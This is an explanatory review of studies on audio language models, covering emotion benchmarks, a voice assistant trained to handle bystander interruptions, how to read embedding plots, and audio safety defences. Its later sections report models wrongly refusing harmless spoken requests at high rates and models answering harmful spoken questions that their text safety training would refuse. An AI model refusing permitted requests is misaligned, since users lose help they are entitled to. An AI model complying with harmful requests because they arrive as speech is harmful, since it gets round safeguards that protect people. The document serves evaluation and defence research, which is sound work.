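LISTEN is a benchmark that tests whether audio language models judge emotion by the words or by the voice. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) built its 7,939 multiple-choice questions from existing recordings and describe it in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* The words are emotionally neutral, match the emotion in the voice, conflict with it, or are absent, as in a sigh or a laugh. When there are words, models receive the transcript, the audio or both. The researchers tested six models, one of them with text only.

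Some models choose "neutral" far more often than any other answer, so the usual chance level can be misleading. The researchers therefore calculated how often each model would be right if it kept its overall mix of answers but assigned them to clips at random:

$$E[\text{accuracy}] = \sum_i p_i q_i$$

Here $p_i$ is how often the model gives answer $i$, and $q_i$ is how often that answer is correct. The table shows this baseline in brackets for two of the models:

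| Words | Input | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni | Always choosing the most common emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Transcript | 96.6% (96.6%) | 85.4% (84.1%) | 100% |
| Neutral | Audio | 34.9% (12.8%) | 34.0% (10.9%) | 16.9% |
| Neutral | Both | 41.7% (12.9%) | 19.8% (11.8%) | 16.9% |
| Agree with voice | Audio | 37.6% (16.9%) | 36.6% (14.1%) | 26.5% |
| Conflict with voice | Audio | 36.9% (22.5%) | 38.5% (29.5%) | 39.0% |
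| None | Audio | 15.7% (9.3%) | 22.7% (11.4%) | 32.6% |

The first row shows why the baseline matters. The correct answer for every neutral transcript is "neutral", so a model can score 96.6 per cent just by answering "neutral" 96.6 per cent of the time.

Chen, Guo and colleagues conclude that the models mostly "transcribe" and do not "listen". The results for conflicting cues support a weaker version of this, since with audio alone neither model in the table does better than always giving the most common answer. But with neutral words, both models score more than 20 points above their baselines. Actors read the same neutral sentences with different emotions, so the models are most likely responding to tone of voice, though not very accurately.

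Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 34.0 to 19.8 per cent when it also received the transcript, which is striking because the transcript contains only words already in the audio. The drop suggests that written words make the model more likely to answer "neutral". However, the change in question wording may also contribute, because the audio questions are about the voice, while those for combined input can be about both words and voice. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with the transcript.

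LISTEN also doesn't consist entirely of matched pairs. The clips in which words and voice conflict are sarcastic lines from television, while the clips in which they agree come from other collections. Differences in recording and topic could therefore affect the comparison.

The transcripts' labels are another problem. Chen, Ho and colleagues, who ran the study of conflicting tone and literal meaning, point out that many of the labels came from people who had heard or watched the original performance. For example, "Somebody please call 911" is labelled as happiness. The researchers gave 651 transcripts to a text model and sorted both its answers and LISTEN's labels into positive, neutral and negative. The answers matched the labels only 36.9 per cent of the time. The text model isn't always right, but low scores on these transcripts are poor evidence of how well a model understands the words.

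Two other studies had results broadly consistent with LISTEN's. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on synthetic speech in which the words conveyed one emotion and the voice another, and found that the models relied mostly on the words. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) used acted, conversational and spontaneous recordings instead of creating conflicts. It estimated the emotion of the words and of the voice separately and measured the distance between them. In all three collections, a larger mismatch made errors more likely when the model received audio.

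Jing and Laban also warn against using one model for the transcript and another for the audio. When they changed only the model that processed the transcripts, the link between mismatch and error reversed in one collection. Showing what the audio adds requires using the same model in both conditions.

### Conflicting tone and meaning, before and after fine-tuning

Chen, Ho and colleagues combined a behavioural test with probes on their synthetic clips, which cross vocal emotion with the sentiment of the words. They asked each model to name both, so a model that relied only on the words would often get the vocal emotion wrong.

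At first, the models rarely recognised a conflict between voice and words. When an angry voice spoke positive words, Qwen2-Audio classified both correctly in 2 per cent of clips, Kimi-Audio in 27 per cent and Audio Flamingo 3 in 44 per cent. When a disgusted voice spoke positive words, no model classified both correctly in any clip. When the voice was emotional but the words were neutral, the models usually answered "neutral" for both.

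The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clips of the same kind, with different actors and sentences from the test clips. They ran the behavioural test and the probes before and after:

| Measure | Qwen2-Audio | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names the emotion in the voice | 35.6% → 78.3% | 42.1% → 75.2% | 42.6% → 75.1% |
| Probe reads it from the audio encoder | 75.4% → 77.9% | 75.6% → 75.6% | 75.1% → 77.6% |
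| Probe reads it from the last language-model layer tested | 58.7% → 75.4% | 67.5% → 66.5% | 66.6% → 73.2% |
| Model names the sentiment of the words | 66.9% → 87.6% | 72.2% → 89.6% | 78.0% → 90.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the probe identified the emotion from the embeddings much more accurately than the models did in their answers. The probe's accuracy fell across the language model's layers, but even in the last layers it was well above the accuracy of the models' answers.

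Kimi-Audio provides the best evidence that a model's use of information can change without much change in how well a probe can read that information. Its answers became 33 points more accurate, while the probe's accuracy didn't change in the encoder and rose by less than six points at any layer. A plot of its embeddings might have looked much the same before and after, even though its behaviour changed a lot. In Qwen2-Audio, the emotion also became much easier to read from the later layers, so more than one thing may have changed.

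Chen, Ho and colleagues caution that their probes don't show how a model reaches its answer. The comparison between probe and answer is also slightly uneven, because the probe was trained on this dataset and chose between its five emotions, while the original models had no such training and chose between eight, three of which never occurred in the dataset. Some of the initial gap may therefore reflect unfamiliar labels.

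After fine-tuning, the models matched the intended emotion more often than the human listeners who had checked a sample of the clips. The models may have learned how these particular actors and this synthesiser express each emotion. Most of the improvement did not carry over to recordings from LISTEN. Accuracy at identifying the emotion in the voice rose from 51.5 to 57.0 per cent for Qwen2-Audio and from 60.7 to 62.0 for Audio Flamingo 3, but fell from 51.6 to 48.1 for Kimi-Audio. The fall may be because Kimi-Audio's original training had included some of LISTEN's source collections.

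### Harmful-sounding speech in a harmless setting

*AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) pairs spoken requests that sound harmful with background sounds that make them harmless, whereas the cue in the previous two studies was in the voice. For instance, a request about how to kill everyone in a building would mean something different over the sounds of a video game.

The main test has 500 clips, with ten requests for each of 50 background scenes. Other language models checked that each request was harmless in its setting. Three people also judged 50 of the clips and considered 92 per cent of the requests harmful on their own and 95 per cent harmless with the background.

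The researchers tested 12 models, which wrongly refused between 17.8 per cent (Qwen2-Audio) and 66.2 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) of the harmless clips. These figures don't show whether the background made any difference, because a model might refuse few requests of any kind. For that, you need the refusal rate for the same requests without the background. The study combines the two rates into one score, $M$, from which you can work it out. If $O$ is the refusal rate with the background and $T$ the rate without it, then

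$$M = \frac{2T(1-O)}{T+(1-O)}, \qquad T = \frac{M(1-O)}{2(1-O)-M}$$

Solving for $T$ gives these results for six of the models:

| Model | Refuses the request alone | Refuses it with the background |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 90% | 30% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 83% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83% | 66% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 69% | 49% |
| GPT-Audio | 42% | 43% |
| GPT-Audio-Mini | 26% | 20% |

Qwen2-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse the requests equally often without the background, but adding it affects Qwen2-Audio much more. GPT-Audio-Mini's rate of wrongful refusals is nearly as low as Qwen2-Audio's, but mainly because GPT-Audio-Mini refuses few of these requests in the first place. The background barely changes GPT-Audio's overall refusal rate, though it may still change the response to individual requests.

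The drop in refusals for Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio could mean that they understood the setting, or that background noise made the harmful words harder for them to recognise, even though people found the speech clear. A useful control would play each request over a background that doesn't explain it, such as kitchen sounds behind a request about a game. If refusals fell just as much, the meaning of the background would not be the reason.

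The criterion for refusal is also broad enough to include any statement that the model is unable to do something, such as "I cannot see", so some of the refusals may have nothing to do with safety.

When the researchers kept the audio but added a written description of the background, the average rate of wrongful refusals fell for every model. They conclude that the models underuse the background when deciding whether to refuse. They may be right, but the description would also help a model that had failed to recognise the background. The result shows that the models can use the information in written form, but not that they had already obtained it from the audio.

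A second experiment provides better evidence on this point, because it gave the models no extra information about the scene. The researchers told three models to describe the background themselves, work out what the speaker probably wanted, and only then respond. Wrongful refusals fell from 43.0 to 18.0 per cent for GPT-Audio, from 31.2 to 5.2 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 43.2 to 20.6 for MiMo-V2-Omni. If their descriptions were accurate, the models could already hear the background but had not fully used it. However, the instructions also asked whether the setting made the request "clearly benign", which might encourage a model to answer anything. Trying the same instructions on the requests without a background would test for this, since refusals there should stay high.

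GPT-Audio and MiMo-V2-Omni also judged that the written descriptions matched the background in 98 and 100 per cent of clips. A model that always answered "yes" would score 100 per cent, so these results alone don't show that the models can hear the background. Including descriptions taken from other clips would test whether they can. Adding these wrong descriptions to the refusal test would also show whether refusals fall because of the description's content or because any description is present.

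Finally, the researchers varied the voice while keeping the words and background the same. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8 per cent of harmless requests in a male voice and 41.8 per cent in a female voice, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 48.1 and 41.7 per cent. A safety filter shouldn't be even this sensitive to the voice. The effects of emotion and speed had no consistent direction across models.

### Combining the plot with the behaviour

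A matched-pair test on the recordings in a plot has four possible combinations of results. "Sensitive" here means the output changes consistently with the property, by more than it varies between repeated runs.

| Plot | Behaviour | Likely explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated | Sensitive | The model uses the property, or a confound such as a join or a difference in loudness affects both results | Repeat both tests with new voices and sentences and with the confound balanced, and check that the output changes in the right direction |
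| Separated | Not sensitive | The model represents the property but doesn't use it, later layers lose it, the task doesn't call for it, or a confound separates the plot | Ask the model about the property directly, then repeat the task with a reminder to attend to it, and probe the later layers |
| Not separated | Sensitive | The property has little effect on distances, pooling has blurred it, it is clearer at another layer, or the model mishears one version | Compare the model's transcripts of both versions, then run probes and ABX tests at several layers, using the part of the clip where the versions differ |
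| Not separated | Not sensitive | The model doesn't detect the property, detects it only weakly without using it, or the difference in the recordings is too subtle | Check that people can hear the difference, probe the early layers, and try a stronger version of the cue on a task where it should matter |

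## Worked case: one voice or two in a voice assistant

Lee and colleagues trained a voice assistant to handle interruptions by a second person. Using clips like the pasta exchange, they compared its replies to one-voice and two-voice clips and plotted its embeddings with t-SNE. After training, the two kinds of clip were separated in the plot and the assistant replied to them differently, but either the second voice or a confound could explain these results.

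### When a bystander interrupts

The April 2026 study deals with assistants that reply after the talking has stopped. One person makes a request, someone else breaks in, and the assistant receives both utterances as a single recording. In one example, a user asked which company had developed the game Uncharted, and a bystander said to check first whether it was a Sony exclusive. Qwen2.5-Omni named the developer of a game supposedly called "You Gotta check if it's a Sony Exclusive first".

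In another example, the user asked which company had developed the Xbox, and the bystander said to ask about the PlayStation instead. Kimi-Audio answered only the question about the PlayStation. It gave the same answer when a single voice spoke both parts, which was correct there because the speaker had changed their mind.

People differ in how they want an assistant to treat bystanders, so Lee and colleagues chose one policy and trained the assistant to follow it. They call an interruption "actionable" if it helps with the request, in which case the assistant should mention the suggestion and ask the user to confirm it. For example, if the user asks to add coffee to the shopping list and a bystander says "Get the decaf one", the assistant should offer to add decaf. All other interruptions are "ignorable", and the assistant should answer the original request as if the bystander hadn't spoken.

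### Interruptions and hard negatives

The requests came from VoiceAssistant-400K, a dataset introduced in *Mini-Omni* (2024). A language model rewrote each request as natural speech and added an interruption based on one of 26 scenarios, such as correcting a date, supplying a forgotten name or changing the subject. The speech synthesiser Chatterbox then voiced the request and the interruption, copying the voices of two different people from a pool of about 5,000 audiobook readers. This produced about 80,000 two-voice clips, half of them actionable and half ignorable.

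To keep the model from recognising interruptions by their wording alone, Lee and colleagues had a language model pick out transcripts that one person could plausibly say, such as a request to make a sentence more formal followed by "No, make it sound more casual instead". They used Chatterbox to synthesise about 8,000 of these entirely in the first speaker's voice. Each of these hard negatives has the same transcript as a two-voice clip, so the model can't distinguish the two by their words.

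The two sets make up the 88,000 training examples. The researchers fine-tuned one version of Qwen2.5-Omni on the interruptions alone, a second on the interruptions and ordinary one-person requests, and a third on those plus the hard negatives.

### The two tests and the gap between them

TPI-Test, named after "third-party interruption", contains 2,000 two-voice clips covering all 26 scenarios. Janus-Test contains 2,000 one-voice clips, made in the same way as the hard negatives, with transcripts that could pass for interruptions. For both tests, a language model judged whether each reply followed the policy for interruptions. Following it is correct on TPI-Test but an error on Janus-Test, where nobody interrupts.

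The scores roughly show how often each model treated a clip as an interruption:

| Training | TPI-Test (two voices) | Janus-Test (one voice) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-Omni) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Interruptions only | 0.82 | 0.86 | −0.04 |
| Interruptions and ordinary requests | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Interruptions, ordinary requests and hard negatives | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

Neither test is enough on its own. The three trained models look equally good on TPI-Test, where a model that treated every clip as an interruption could get a perfect score. The untrained model looks best on Janus-Test, where a model that never reacted to interruptions would get a perfect score of 0. Both of these hypothetical models would have a gap of 0.

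The second row is unsurprising because every clip in that model's training data contained an interruption. Nothing in training required the model to distinguish clips with interruptions from clips without them.

Adding ordinary requests gave the next model examples with one voice, but those requests also had different wording. The model could tell the two kinds of clip apart by wording alone, and it still treated two thirds of the Janus-Test clips as interruptions. Lee and colleagues call this "semantic shortcut learning". After the hard negatives were added, wording no longer separated the two kinds of clip when the transcript was ambiguous. The rate of clips treated as interruptions then fell to 0.16 on Janus-Test and hardly changed on TPI-Test.

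### What the scores can and can't show

The untrained model's score of 0.24 is based on its replies, so it doesn't show what share of the interruptions the model detected. A reply to an actionable interruption counts as correct only if it asks the user for confirmation, which the model hasn't been trained to do. For ignorable interruptions, any reply that answers only the first utterance counts, whether or not the model detected a second voice. Ignorable interruptions make up 42 per cent of TPI-Test, so a model that always answered only the first utterance would score about 0.42.

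A low score doesn't necessarily mean the replies are poor either. ChatGPT-4o-audio scored only 0.21 on TPI-Test, but the judge rated the helpfulness of its replies 4.06 out of 5, compared with 4.16 for the final model.

The same problem affects a prompting experiment. The researchers told the untrained model that several people were in the room and, depending on the clip, that it should take the second speaker into account or ignore them. Its score rose from 0.24 to 0.37. They conclude that prompting can't make up for the model's inability to tell speakers apart. However, the prompt for actionable interruptions didn't tell the model to ask for confirmation, so a sensible reply that used the bystander's suggestion could still fail.

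The judge seems fairly reliable on TPI-Test, where its verdicts had a correlation of 0.87 with human raters' verdicts. The researchers report no comparison with human raters for Janus-Test, but a second language model agreed with the judge about as closely there (0.86).

The two tests also share only some of their transcripts. Some bystanders in TPI-Test say things like "He's asking to add bread", which would make little sense from the person making the request. Janus-Test leaves out such transcripts. A model that used only the words could therefore treat more clips as interruptions on TPI-Test than on Janus-Test, and have a positive gap without detecting a second voice.

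### How similar the replies are

For the transcripts that appear in both tests, Lee and colleagues compared each model's replies to the two-voice and one-voice versions using two measures of shared wording. BLEU is based on the short sequences of words that occur in both replies, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order. Both scores are 1 for identical replies.

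| Model | Gap between the tests | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT-4o-audio | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| VITA-Audio | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, untrained | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Trained on interruptions only | −0.04 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary requests added | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Hard negatives added | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

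The second voice hardly changed Kimi-Audio's replies, yet the model's gap is 0.09, probably because of the transcripts that the two tests don't share. The gaps for untrained Qwen2.5-Omni (0.12) and the model trained with ordinary requests (0.15) are not much larger, so they are weak evidence that either model responds to the second voice.

A gap of 0.67 is much harder to explain by wording, though not impossible. Let $a$ be the share of TPI-Test transcripts that are as ambiguous as those in Janus-Test. A model that ignored the sound would treat this share as interruptions only 16 per cent of the time, as it does on Janus-Test. Even if it treated all the others as interruptions, its score on TPI-Test could be no higher than

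$$0.16\,a + (1-a)$$

Reaching 0.83 would require $a$ to be at most about 0.20. The paper doesn't report this share, but a value below 20 per cent is conceivable because there are only about 8,000 hard negatives for 80,000 interruptions.

The similarity scores make it unlikely that the final model went only by the words. Adding hard negatives lowered the ROUGE-L between its replies to identical words from 0.58 to 0.34, a drop that would not be expected if the model ignored the voices. The best check would be a joint score for the shared transcripts, which counts a pair as correct only if the model treats the two-voice version as an interruption and the one-voice version as a single speaker.

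High similarity is more informative than low similarity. For example, without any training on interruptions, Qwen3-Omni gave replies nearly as dissimilar as the final model's, but its gap was only 0.18. A likely reason is randomness in how it chooses words. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at 0 a model always picks the most likely next word. *HEAR Who Said What* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study with the same lead author, used a temperature of 0.6 for Qwen3-Omni and 0 for Qwen2.5-Omni. If the interruption study did the same, Qwen3-Omni might have given two different replies to the same clip.

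Some of the difference may still come from the voices. The follow-up study tested whether models could find the part of a conversation where the speaker changed or people talked at once. Choosing from five options, Qwen3-Omni was right 34 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-Omni was right 20 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Playing each clip to Qwen3-Omni twice would show how much its replies vary when the audio is the same.

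### The t-SNE plot

Lee and colleagues plotted embeddings from the language-model part of the untrained model and the three trained versions. Blue dots are two-voice interruptions, red dots are hard negatives, and green dots are other one-voice utterances.

For the untrained model, the one-voice and two-voice dots overlapped heavily, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign of "no acoustic discrimination". After training on interruptions and ordinary requests, the colours still overlapped, especially red and blue. After training with hard negatives, the plot showed three separate clusters, with red between blue and green. They say red falls there because hard negatives resemble interruptions in meaning and single-speaker utterances in sound. On their project page, they conclude that the model has learned to tell speakers apart "from acoustic cues alone".

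A property can be present in embeddings without affecting which points are neighbours, so the models in the first three plots may still have encoded the distinction despite the overlap. If the untrained model already encoded the second voice, training on hard negatives made it use information it had. Fine-tuning had a similar effect on Kimi-Audio's use of vocal emotion in Chen, Ho and colleagues' study.

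Neither the paper nor the project page reports the layer, the pooling or position, the perplexity, the seed, the number of runs or the number of clips, all of which can affect how the groups look. The paper doesn't state whether the plotted clips come from the training data, but the red ones might, since they are labelled "hard negatives". If so, the final model had already learned to reply to those exact recordings, while the other three had not. A plot of Janus-Test clips and their two-voice counterparts would avoid this problem.

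### What the middle position can prove

If three clusters landed in a row in random order, the red one would be in the middle a third of the time. Its middle position is therefore weak evidence unless it recurs across runs or the clusters' average embeddings have the same arrangement in the original space.

Even then, it would not show which properties the model uses. Suppose the average embedding of the green clips is $g$. Let $u$ be the shift caused by everything that distinguishes red clips from green ones, and $v$ the shift caused by everything that distinguishes blue clips from red ones. The three averages are

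$$\text{green} = g, \qquad \text{red} = g + u, \qquad \text{blue} = g + u + v$$

The squared distance between green and blue is then

$$\|u+v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 + 2\,u\cdot v$$

Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, so the last term is close to zero. Green and blue are then further from each other than either is from red. For example, if both shifts have length 1, green and blue are each 1 away from red and about 1.41 away from each other.

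The hard negatives should therefore be in the middle whenever they share one property with each of the other groups and the model represents both properties. Lee and colleagues suggest that $u$ represents meaning and $v$ represents the number of voices. But the hard negatives would also be in the middle if $u$ represented the speech synthesiser and $v$ represented overlapping speech.

### Three other explanations for the clusters

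The clusters could reflect the replies the model learned to give. Two-voice clips with actionable interruptions call for a question to the user, while one-voice clips call for a direct answer. If the embeddings come from the end of the prompt in a late layer, they may separate because the model is about to produce different kinds of reply. Something in the recording would still be affecting the output, but the plot would show much the same thing as the behavioural test and wouldn't be separate evidence of how the model represents voices.

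The researchers could check this by colouring actionable and ignorable interruptions differently. Both have two voices, but the model should ask for confirmation after an actionable interruption and answer the original request after an ignorable one. Two separate clusters would suggest that the layout follows the replies, or perhaps the content of the interruptions. A single mixed cluster would suggest that it follows something all the two-voice clips share.

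Overlapping speech is a more serious alternative. In the two-voice clips, the second person starts talking about half a second before the first has finished, whereas in the one-voice clips the synthesiser speaks the whole text continuously. The overlap covers about 12 positions, at one vector per 40 milliseconds. A model could separate blue from red by detecting this overlap, without comparing the voices before and after it. Training with hard negatives would reward this cue as much as a change of voice, because both distinguish the same clips.

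The overlap can also change which words the model recognizes. In the Uncharted example, Qwen2.5-Omni missed the name of the game and the bystander's "Wait". In another clip, ChatGPT-4o-audio recognized only "man" when the bystander cut into the word "manifold". Lee and colleagues kept only test clips that Whisper transcribed perfectly, but the assistant they tested may still have misrecognized words in some of them. If so, the two versions of an exchange would differ in the words it recognized, even though their transcripts match.

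The third alternative is the source of the ordinary requests. For this data, the paper cites *SLAM-Omni* (2024), which used the synthesiser CosyVoice and a different pool of voices to produce the users' speech. If the green dots are these requests, they differ from the red ones in synthesiser, voices and wording, and probably in length, because each contains one utterance instead of two. Each clip in both groups has only one voice, so the space between green and red isn't evidence about the number of voices. But if the same green clips appear in all four plots, the synthesiser can't be the whole explanation, because the colours overlapped in the first three plots despite the same difference in synthesiser.

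The synthesiser may matter more for interpreting the model trained without hard negatives. If the ordinary requests in its training data came from CosyVoice, it could have learned to treat anything spoken by Chatterbox as an interruption. Chatterbox also produced the Janus-Test clips, so the rate of 0.67 might partly reflect a synthesiser shortcut instead of a semantic one. The hard negatives would have weakened both shortcuts, because they combine Chatterbox speech and interruption-like wording with a single voice. The researchers could separate the two shortcuts by generating ordinary requests with Chatterbox and counting how often this model treats them as interruptions.

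### Which of these problems affect the behavioural tests

The behavioural tests share only some of the plot's weaknesses. They are meant to measure replies, so the first alternative isn't a problem for them. The difference between Chatterbox and CosyVoice can't explain the final model's gap of 0.67 either, because Chatterbox produced the clips for both tests.

But the tests have the same problem with overlap. TPI-Test clips contain overlapping speech and Janus-Test clips don't, so a model that detected only overlap could do well on both. A model could also use the join between separately synthesised utterances, or differences in background noise between the two reference recordings. No pair of speakers appears in both the training and test data, which prevents the model from relying on familiar pairs of voices but doesn't remove these cues.

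The researchers also tested the final model on 100 real recordings of interruptions. Sixteen came from recorded meetings and 25 from the television series *Friends*. The other 59 were new recordings of four people acting out scripts from TPI-Test in an echoing room, in a hallway and outdoors. The share of replies that followed the policy rose from 0.17 for the untrained model to 0.60 for the final one. With 100 clips, the margin of error on the 0.60 is about 0.10 either way.

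This is good evidence that the training carries over to natural speech, since synthesiser artefacts can't explain success on recordings of real people. But the score is well below the 0.83 on TPI-Test, and all 100 recordings contain an interruption. Without a real-speech version of Janus-Test, a model that treated every clip as an interruption could also do well. The paper doesn't report results on these recordings for the two models trained without hard negatives, which might have scored just as high by relying on the words. The researchers could have tested this with little extra work by asking each of the four actors to read both parts of the 59 scripts alone.

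The follow-up study fills some of these gaps, but for a different model. Lee, Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni on recordings of conversations in which they had replaced the voice of one utterance while keeping the words. They made the voice-swapped test clips with a different synthesiser from the one used for training. The swap changes the right answer, and their main reasoning score counts a pair only if the model answers correctly both before and after it. The model got 60 per cent of pairs right with hard negatives in the training data, compared with 43 per cent without them.

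In another of their tests, two people state their preferences and one of them then asks a question such as "What is my favorite city?" The model has to recognise the speaker's voice to answer. The question follows a short pause, so detecting overlap doesn't help. On 50 such conversations recorded by real people, accuracy rose from 50 per cent, which is chance, to 98 per cent after training. A speech model can therefore learn to use voices. But this model was larger than the interruption model, and its training rewarded it for writing a transcript with speaker labels before answering. The result makes it more plausible that the interruption model also learned to use voices, but doesn't show that it did. The follow-up study relies on behavioural tests and has no plot of embeddings.

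### What would decide between the explanations

The behavioural results make it very likely that the final assistant responds to an acoustic difference between one-voice and two-voice clips, but they don't show whether it responds to the change of voice, the overlap or both. The plot shows that this difference, or the reply it leads to, is large enough somewhere in the language model to affect which clips are neighbours, but it doesn't help identify the cue. "Acoustic discrimination" is therefore a reasonable description of the evidence, but neither the plot nor the tests support "speaker identity".

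Varying the voices and the overlap separately would show which cue the assistant uses. A synthesiser can even produce a clip that no person could, in which a voice talks over itself:

| Clip | Expected reaction if the model uses the voices | Expected reaction if it uses the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Two voices with overlap, as in TPI-Test | Interruption | Interruption |
| Two voices with a short pause between them | Interruption | Single speaker |
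| One continuous voice, as in Janus-Test | Single speaker | Single speaker |
| One voice that overlaps itself | Single speaker | Interruption |

The second and fourth rows distinguish the two explanations. The second matters more, because people often interrupt just after someone has finished, and an assistant that relied on overlap would miss those interruptions. The fourth clip is so unnatural that the model might react to its strangeness.

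The embeddings need a similar comparison. The plot has interruption-like wording in one voice and in two, but ordinary wording only in one. The missing group is ordinary requests in which a second voice takes over halfway through. Chatterbox would generate all four groups. If a probe trained to tell one voice from two on the interruption-like clips also worked on the ordinary requests, it couldn't be relying on the wording. If the voices didn't overlap, it couldn't be relying on overlap either.

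An ABX test could then measure how strongly the embeddings group by number of voices, by checking whether the two-voice version of one exchange is closer to the two-voice version of a different exchange than to the one-voice version of the same exchange. Running this test and the probe at every layer of all four models would show whether the untrained model already encoded the second voice, and whether the hard negatives made the distinction more prominent or only changed how the model replied.

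## Worked case: harmful and harmless spoken requests

For a safety filter, unlike for the voice assistant, separation by sound is a nuisance, and researchers hope to see separation by meaning. Published plots have been misleading both when harmful and harmless recordings separated and when they overlapped. In the first case, a speech synthesiser caused the clear separation. In the second, the plot showed the encoder of a model that refused nearly every harmful prompt plotted.

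### Mixed points as a sign of missing safety training

Most audio language models are built around a text model that already refuses many harmful requests. Researchers want to know whether it still refuses when the same request is spoken. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) plotted harmful and harmless questions with t-SNE. The spoken harmful and harmless questions were mixed together, which they took as a sign that safety training in text had not carried over to speech.

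The same team then built a defence on this reading in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2025). They start from the premise that a safe model's embeddings form two clusters, one for questions it answers and one for questions it refuses, while an unsafe model's form a single mixed cloud. Their training moves the two kinds of question apart so that the model refuses more of the harmful ones.

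They used the vector at the last position of the language model's last layer, from which the model computes the first word of its reply. The Qwen models they tested typically begin a refusal with "I", as in "I'm sorry". The researchers estimated a shift $r$ that makes this word more likely. They then trained the model to produce $h + r$ for a harmful question and $h - r$ for a harmless one, where $h$ is the original vector. If the average vectors of the two groups originally differ by $d$, the targets differ by

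$$(d + r) - (-r) = d + 2r$$

The researchers plotted Qwen-Audio's representations of harmful and harmless questions before training and after one, three and ten passes through the data. The two kinds of question were mixed at first and formed two clusters by the end. The training was designed to produce this separation, so the final plot mainly confirms that it worked and isn't separate evidence that the model recognises harm.

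The first plot is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a vector that determines the first word of a reply mostly reflects how the model is about to respond. If Qwen-Audio was about to answer both harmful and harmless questions, their vectors could mix even if earlier layers distinguished them.

The harmful and harmless recordings are well matched. The researchers took 700 harmful questions, 50 from each of 14 categories, and had a language model change one to three words to make each one harmless. For example, a question about teaching a dog to kill cats became one about teaching it to befriend them. They generated both versions with Google's speech synthesiser, using a randomly chosen American voice for each clip, so sound can't easily explain a separation between the two sets.

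The behavioural results are the best evidence for the defence. The researchers tested three models on a separate set of spoken questions, with five attempts at each:

| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless questions refused | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 56.7% → 7.5% | 1.1% → 2.5% | 6.03 → 5.43 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 28.1% → 5.9% | 1.3% → 2.1% | 6.86 → 6.83 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 10.0% → 2.1% | 1.7% → 2.2% | 5.59 → 5.53 |

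The third column matters because a model that refused everything would have a perfect score in the second.

Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler method that trained only the first word of the reply. It reduced Qwen-Audio's harmful answers to 7.6 per cent, but the model refused 7.8 per cent of harmless questions. When they replaced the reworded harmless questions in the training data with unrelated ones, harmful answers fell to 2.1 per cent, but wrongful refusals rose to 18.1 per cent. The model had apparently learned to refuse harmless questions that resembled harmful ones. The reworded questions work like the hard negatives in the voice assistant's training, except that they differ in meaning instead of voice.

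### Separate groups in a model that often complies

A model can be unsafe even when a plot of its layers separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) plotted harmful and harmless questions in Qwen2-Audio. When the questions were written, the two groups overlapped in the early layers and separated in the middle ones. When they were spoken, the groups were separate at every depth, yet Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 51.6 per cent of the harmful spoken questions.

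Lin and colleagues studied defences that adjust a model's internal vectors as it answers, and they treat the separation as a problem for these defences. They argue that the gap between the spoken groups leaves no workable path from one to the other.

Because the harmful and harmless requests separate even in the earliest layers, the model may be separating them by sound. The researchers closely reworded each harmful question to make it harmless, for example by changing a request to make a fake bank statement into one about obtaining an official one. They used the same OpenAI synthesiser for both versions, but the paper doesn't name the voices. Using different voices for the two groups could produce the same separation. Lin and colleagues suggest instead that the groups separate early because speech has already passed through a deep encoder before it reaches the language model. Colouring the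 plot by voice would help to decide between these explanations.

They also compared the groups using centred kernel alignment, which gave 0.06 for speech and 0.67 for text. They take the low speech score as confirmation of a large gap between the groups. However, centred kernel alignment ignores any difference between the groups' averages, so the low score shows only that the pattern of similarities among the harmful questions differs from the pattern among their harmless counterparts. A silhouette score would have measured the gap more directly.

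### The same recordings through three encoders

Roh and colleagues plotted the same harmful and harmless recordings with three encoders. The harmful recordings came from AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, and the harmless ones from SD-QA, a collection of 6,083 spoken factual questions. For the Whisper and WavLM plots, they averaged the vectors over time. For the third, they transcribed the speech and encoded the text with Sentence-BERT, which represents the meaning of written sentences.

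| Encoder | What its embeddings reflect | Harmful and harmless recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | Words and sound | Heavily mixed |
| Sentence-BERT | Words only | Moderately separated |
| WavLM | Mainly voice, rhythm and recording conditions, according to the researchers | Most clearly separated |

The WavLM plot is the least informative about harm, even though it separates the harmful and harmless requests most clearly. One synthesis engine produced every harmful recording, while people from 11 English-speaking regions recorded the harmless ones. A model that separated synthetic from natural speech would produce the same two groups as one that separated harmful from harmless requests.

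Roh and colleagues recognise this. They attribute the clear separation to artefacts of the synthesiser and list the single engine among the study's limitations.

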